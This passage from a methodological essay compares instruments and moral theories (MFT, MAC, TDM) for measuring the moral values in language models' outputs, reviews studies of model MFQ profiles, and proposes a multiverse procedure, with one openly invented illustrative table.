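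Low agreement between instruments does not show which one is right. Stecker and Hopp had one human benchmark, the passages that the Manifesto Project's coders had marked as "traditional morality", and CCR matched it best. But the benchmark covers a single broad topic, so the match does not validate CCR's scores for fairness or loyalty.

They also scored each manifesto in its original language with a translated version of the instrument. CCR scores correlated with the English scores at around 0.6. Most DDR correlations were above 0.6, while those for the MFD ranged from 0 to just over 0.5. The paper's discussion describes DDR as the least consistent across languages, which does not fit these figures. If a researcher used translated word lists to compare a model's answers in English and German, the lists alone could produce a difference.

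Stecker and Hopp repeated a study by Bos and Minihold, who had asked whether a party's cultural position, on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist, predicts its moral language. For the 92 manifestos with suitable expert ratings of the party, the answer depended on the instrument. More traditional parties used less fairness language when measured with the MFD and MFD 2.0, but more when measured with CCR. Instruments also gave significant effects in opposite directions for the virtue pole of sanctity. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship.

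Some of these effects are probably due to chance. Five foundations, two poles and six instruments allow up to 60 regressions, and about three would be significant at the 5 percent level even if ideology had no effect. Chance is a less convincing explanation for fairness, where several instruments gave significant but conflicting results. A researcher who used only one instrument would not have seen the conflict.

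### What carries over to model outputs

The exact correlations do not apply to a model's advice, because manifestos are long, formal and full of policy, while the advice is short and personal. Stecker and Hopp also left out prompted generative models because of their cost, opaque training and variable output, although prompting did well on unfamiliar text in the comparisons described earlier. Their study therefore cannot show whether a good prompt and a good classifier would disagree about advice.

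The weaknesses of the individual instruments carry over to model outputs. DDR averages word vectors the same way for any text, so there is no reason to expect it to separate foundations better in advice than in other text. The eMFD's weights come from political news, so they should suit manifestos better than family disputes. Word lists have already done poorly on model outputs. They matched the intended foundation for little more than half of the justifications that Oliver and colleagues collected.

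More encouragingly, Kirgis found similar differences between developers in his models' ratings and in their comments on the vignettes, which he scored by their closeness to virtue and vice words in an embedding. For example, xAI's models used less care and fairness language than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But he compared the two sets of results by eye and used only one text instrument, so a different one might not have agreed with the ratings.

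### Why word lists agreed about political role-play

Simmons found much more agreement between instruments. Simmons asked four older models (OPT-30B and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) to explain why the behaviour in 3,000 scenarios was moral or immoral. Each prompt gave the model a liberal or conservative identity. Simmons then scored the explanations with all three word lists and, for each foundation, subtracted its share in the conservative explanations from its share in the liberal ones.

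MFT predicts positive differences for care and fairness and negative ones for the binding foundations. Of the 60 differences (four models, five foundations and three word lists), only 11 had the unexpected sign, and all were smaller than one percentage point. The GPT-3.5 models showed the largest effects, especially for care and authority. In OPT and GPT-3, fairness and sanctity stood out.

The 60 results are less independent than they seem. Simmons's shares add up to 1 for every text, so the five differences add up to zero. If a liberal identity raises the combined share of care and fairness, the combined share of the binding foundations must fall by the same amount. Still, if the signs were random, about half of the differences would have been in the wrong direction.

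The study's design explains most of the contrast with the manifestos. Suppose that an instrument's score for a text is

score = moral emphasis + topic error + noise

Topic error is the part of an instrument's error that depends on a text's subject, such as a high sanctity score for any text about swamps. If moral emphasis varies across documents with a variance of 1, and topic error has a variance of 9 and is uncorrelated between two instruments, their scores will correlate at only 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, even without noise. But if each instrument scores two texts about the same scenario, subtracting one text's score from the other's largely cancels the topic error. Noise remains, but Simmons reduced it by averaging over 6,000 matched pairs for each model and word list. Stecker and Hopp compared different manifestos by different parties, so the topic error did not cancel.

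Three other choices made agreement between the instruments more likely. Simmons merged the virtue and vice poles, which avoids conflicts over whether a text upholds or violates a foundation. He also counted only the direction of an effect, which can be the same on two instruments that rank individual texts quite differently. Finally, all three instruments were word lists, and a model that writes as a conservative may use stock words such as "tradition", which any reasonable list would count.

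Comparing two models' answers to the same questions resembles Simmons's design, so many errors caused by topic should cancel out. Comparing logs from two chatbots with different users is closer to the manifesto study, because one group of users may ask more about family or religion. Errors caused by a model's style, such as its stock closing phrases, remain even when the questions are identical.

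### Do models favour care and fairness?

The best-known finding about models' moral profiles is that models favour care and fairness over loyalty, authority and sanctity. This can describe how a model ranks the foundations or how it differs from people, and the evidence for the ranking is stronger.

Early studies did not point to a liberal profile. *AI Psychometrics* reported that its models stressed authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the differences between a model's five scores and the average scores of various human groups. GPT-3 DaVinci2's default answers were 1.23 points from those of conservative internet volunteers, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals. DaVinci2 still gave fairness and care the most weight. It could do this and be closest to conservatives because they value these foundations too, and the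 distance depends on all five scores.

Newer models' scores differ much more from one foundation to another. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models ten times each. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores of some individual models.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
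|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 15** | **4.11** | **4.41** | **2.53** | **2.55** | **1.95** |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

In 14 of the 15 models, both care and fairness scored above all three binding foundations, though only narrowly in GPT-4.1 Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, but its scores may depend on very few answers. Its published standard error for fairness, for example, is 1.00, which is what two usable ratings of 2 and 4 would produce.

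The ranking is a default that can change when a model plays a role. Costa and colleagues also had the models answer as 100 different characters. For one of these, the average authority score was 4.58 and the average fairness score only 3.61.

People rank the foundations much as the models do. In the survey of 1,282 Norwegians used in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), the binding foundations scored 5 to 7 points below care and fairness on the MFQ's 30-point scale. The gap for Costa and colleagues' models is about 11.5 points. The models therefore seem to exaggerate a common human pattern, although one national sample is limited evidence.

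The vignettes support this reading. Kirgis found that models ranked the violations in roughly the same order as an American sample, but rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of the binding foundations less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human ratings.

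Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna to rate their agreement with moral statements. They compared the pooled answers with those of American liberals and conservatives from Graham and colleagues' 2009 study. On a six-point scale, the models scored higher than both groups on every foundation.

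| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Sanctity | +1.70 | +0.65 |
| **Average** | **+0.88** | **+0.70** |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models have no consistent liberal or conservative lean. They suspect that the models may simply tend to agree with statements. If we correct for this by subtracting each column's average from its scores, the models differ from conservatives by less than 0.3 points on every foundation, but remain about 0.8 points higher than liberals on sanctity and 0.7 lower on care. The shape of their profile is therefore closer to the conservative one. When the models answered in a conservative role, only their fairness scores differed significantly from their default scores.

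The choice of models probably explains part of the conflict with Kirgis. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used mostly small or lightly trained models. In Costa and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4o Mini, both small versions of larger models, have the two highest sanctity scores. Kirgis also found smaller models closer to people. The tasks differ too, since agreeing that purity matters is not the same as condemning an impure act, and the human samples were collected years apart.

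None of these profiles shows what a model will say in free text. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared MFQ scores with advice on realistic dilemmas. They had GPT-4o judge whether each piece of advice upheld the relevant foundation, then ranked 16 models by questionnaire score and by advice. The two rankings had weakly positive correlations at best. A model that rates sanctity highly on the MFQ may therefore be no more likely than others to defend it in its advice. GPT-4o's coding errors could have lowered the correlations, and the advice for each foundation covers only a certain kind of dilemma. But the result agrees with the gap Song and colleagues found for Schwartz's values.

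In the forced choices that Wu and colleagues collected, most models put care and fairness first, which gives some independent support for the ranking. It is reasonable to conclude from current evidence that most models tested up to 2025 rate care and fairness above the binding foundations when asked directly. The evidence doesn't justify calling them liberal, because how they compare with people depends on the questions, the models and the human sample.

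### What a MAC coder would ask

No study described here has recoded these profiles under MAC or TDM, so the following readings are reasoning, not findings.

A researcher using MAC would first ask how much of a low loyalty score comes from duties to family and how much from duties to a group. Suppose a model advises on 100 loyalty dilemmas:

| Dilemmas | Number | Model sides with loyalty |
|---|---|---|
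| About relatives | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| About employers, teams or countries | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| **All** | **100** | **40 (40%)** |

Under MFT, this model seems to place little weight on loyalty. Under MAC, it strongly favours family and gives little weight to the group. If the researcher had collected 60 dilemmas about relatives and 40 about groups, the same habits would have produced an overall rate of 50 percent. The low MFT score is therefore partly a result of the mix of questions. Costa and colleagues published their models' ratings for every MFQ question, so researchers could already compare the items about relatives with those about the country, though with only six loyalty items this would be a rough test.

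The researcher would also ask what the model chose instead of loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to respect. A model that advises an employee to report a colleague's false expenses may give some weight to loyalty but more to honesty. MAC could code the competing duty if it were property or reciprocity, but it has no category for honesty.

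The headline finding is hard to express in MAC, which splits up MFT's fairness and leaves much of care without a label. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that MAC also neglects the disgust behind sanctity. MAC coders would therefore have no way to record a model's low sanctity score, and its absence from a MAC profile would not contradict the finding.

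Some findings can be tested under both theories. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Zewail and colleagues asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer an MFT questionnaire. The models overestimated the moral concerns of Western populations and underestimated those of many non-Western ones. The team found the same pattern with a MAC questionnaire and data from 63 countries, so the result is unlikely to depend on MFT's categories. But the study measured models' beliefs about other people, not the values in their own advice, and it used questionnaire ratings for both theories.

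### What a TDM coder would ask

A researcher using TDM would ask whom the model identifies as harmed. A model might rate the employee's jokes with competitors as less wrong than the teenager's chuckle at the amputee only because it identifies no vulnerable victim of the jokes. The apparent preference for care over loyalty would then be a single sensitivity to harm, applied to scenes that differ in how visible the harm is.

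Kirgis found that models' care ratings correlate with their sanctity and authority ratings, which fits this reading but does not establish it. Kirgis suggests that developers' efforts to prevent toxic output explain the correlation, but a general sensitivity to harm would also produce it.

Researchers could test this by asking each model, in separate conversations, who is harmed in each vignette and how badly. They could then compare the wrongness ratings of care and loyalty violations that the model rated equally harmful. If the gap disappeared, perceived harm would be enough to explain it. If the model still judged disloyalty more leniently, MFT's separate categories would help explain the gap. Even a clear result could be misleading, because a model's harm ratings may depend on its judgments of wrongness, as people's seem to.

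### The family-shop answer under every scheme

The table collects the codings of the answer that advises telling the father about the missing money. Each row shows only labels based on stated reasons, unless noted otherwise. The word-list rows use the same assumed matches and weights as earlier.

| Scheme and instrument | Labels | Unfairness to the staff | Sparing the brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT, by hand | Care, fairness | Fairness | Care |
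| MFT, by hand, with the situation | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority | Fairness | Care |
| MFT, prompt | Care, fairness | Fairness | Care |
| MFT, MFD 2.0 | Fairness, loyalty, authority | Fairness | Missed |
| MFT, eMFD | Fairness, just ahead of care | Fairness | Unclear |
| MFQ-2 categories, by hand | Care, proportionality | Proportionality | Care |
| MAC, by hand | Property, fairness, family | Fairness, but debatable | Family |
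| MAC, MAC-D | Mostly family, some fairness | Fairness | Missed |
| TDM protocol | Harm to staff, family and brother | Harm to the staff | Possible harm to the brother |
| Gert's rules | Do not cheat, cause pain or deceive | Do not cheat | Do not cause pain |
| Schwartz's values | Benevolence, perhaps universalism | Either value | Benevolence |
| Value names on a forced choice | Honesty, fairness, trust | Fairness, from the option's label | Compassion, counted as neglected |

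With some reservations, every row supports the claim that the answer favours the people wronged by the theft. Depending on the scheme, that wrong is unfairness, damage or a failure of benevolence. A strict MAC coder might drop the fairness label but would still record the offence against property. In the forced choice, the evidence for the claim is the name someone gave the option, not the wording of the answer.

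Every coding in which a person reads the text supports the claim that the answer also protects the brother, but the word lists and the forced choice do not. The label for the same sentence also changes from care to family.

Broader descriptions of the answer are less well supported. Whether it "defers to authority" depends on whether coders look beyond the stated reasons, and whether it has an "individualizing" profile depends on where the researcher places proportionality. The claim that it "puts family first" is supported mainly by MAC-D. The answer makes no appeal to purity, but the MAC and TDM rows do not confirm this because neither scheme has a purity category.

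### A procedure for testing a claim

Stecker and Hopp use multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. The procedure below extends this idea to moral theories.

1. State the claim before coding anything. An example is "Model A's advice gives loyalty as a reason less often than model B's."
2. Translate the claim into two theories and fix the translation in advance. Here it could be loyalty under MFT, and family or group under MAC. If one theory has no matching category, as with sanctity in MAC, report the claim as specific to the other.
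3. Choose two instruments for each theory that are likely to make different mistakes. The MFD and MFD 2.0 are too similar. A fine-tuned classifier and a prompt would work for MFT, and the eMACD word list and Chen and colleagues' prompt, with definitions added, for MAC. Use different language models for the two prompts, so that one model's habits do not affect both theories.
4. Give every model the same questions, and have people check a sample of each model's answers. Correct the percentages separately for each model.
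5. Report all four results with their margins of error, including those that contradict the claim.
6. Count how many instruments agree on the sign of each difference, and compare their rankings of the models.

Researchers also need to publish their category definitions, because naming a theory does not fully specify them. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) labels 140 moral statements with Schwartz's values, MFT and MAC, but its MAC tags include "autonomy" and "protection", which are not among Curry's seven values. Another researcher's MAC coding of the same statements could therefore look quite different.

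The next table shows invented results for three models. Each number is the difference, in percentage points, between two models' corrected shares of loyalty answers, with a margin of ±3.

| Theory and instrument | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT, classifier | −6 | −5 | +1 |
| MFT, prompt | −5 | −6 | −1 |
| MAC, word list | +4 | −5 | −9 |
| MAC, prompt | −5 | −8 | −3 |

All four instruments show that A appeals to loyalty less than C. Three of the four also show that A appeals to loyalty less than B, but the MAC word list clearly shows the opposite. For B and C, only one difference is larger than its margin.

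Kendall's τ measures how well two instruments agree on the ranking. The two prompts put all three pairs of models in the same order, so τ is 1. The MFT classifier and the MAC word list agree on one pair and disagree on two, so τ is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. With three models, τ can take only four values, so it is not very informative unless many more models are ranked.

Agreement in sign is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Four instruments producing signs at random would all agree one time in eight, and instruments with shared errors would agree even more often. This is why the differences have to exceed their margins and why the human check matters.

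The final wording should depend on which results agree:

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| All four agree | "A appeals to loyalty less than C, under both MFT and MAC" |
| Both instruments for one theory agree, the others conflict | "A appeals to loyalty less than B as MFT defines it; the MAC results conflict" |
| The two instruments for each theory agree, but the theories differ | "The result depends on the definition of loyalty", followed by both results |
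| Most differences are within their margins | No claim about which model appeals to loyalty more |

In the third case, the disagreement can be informative. If A scores lower than B on MFT's loyalty but higher on MAC's family and group values combined, the researcher should look at family and group separately and read the answers on which the theories differ. A's answers might defend relatives more often than B's, in words that the MFT instruments code as care.
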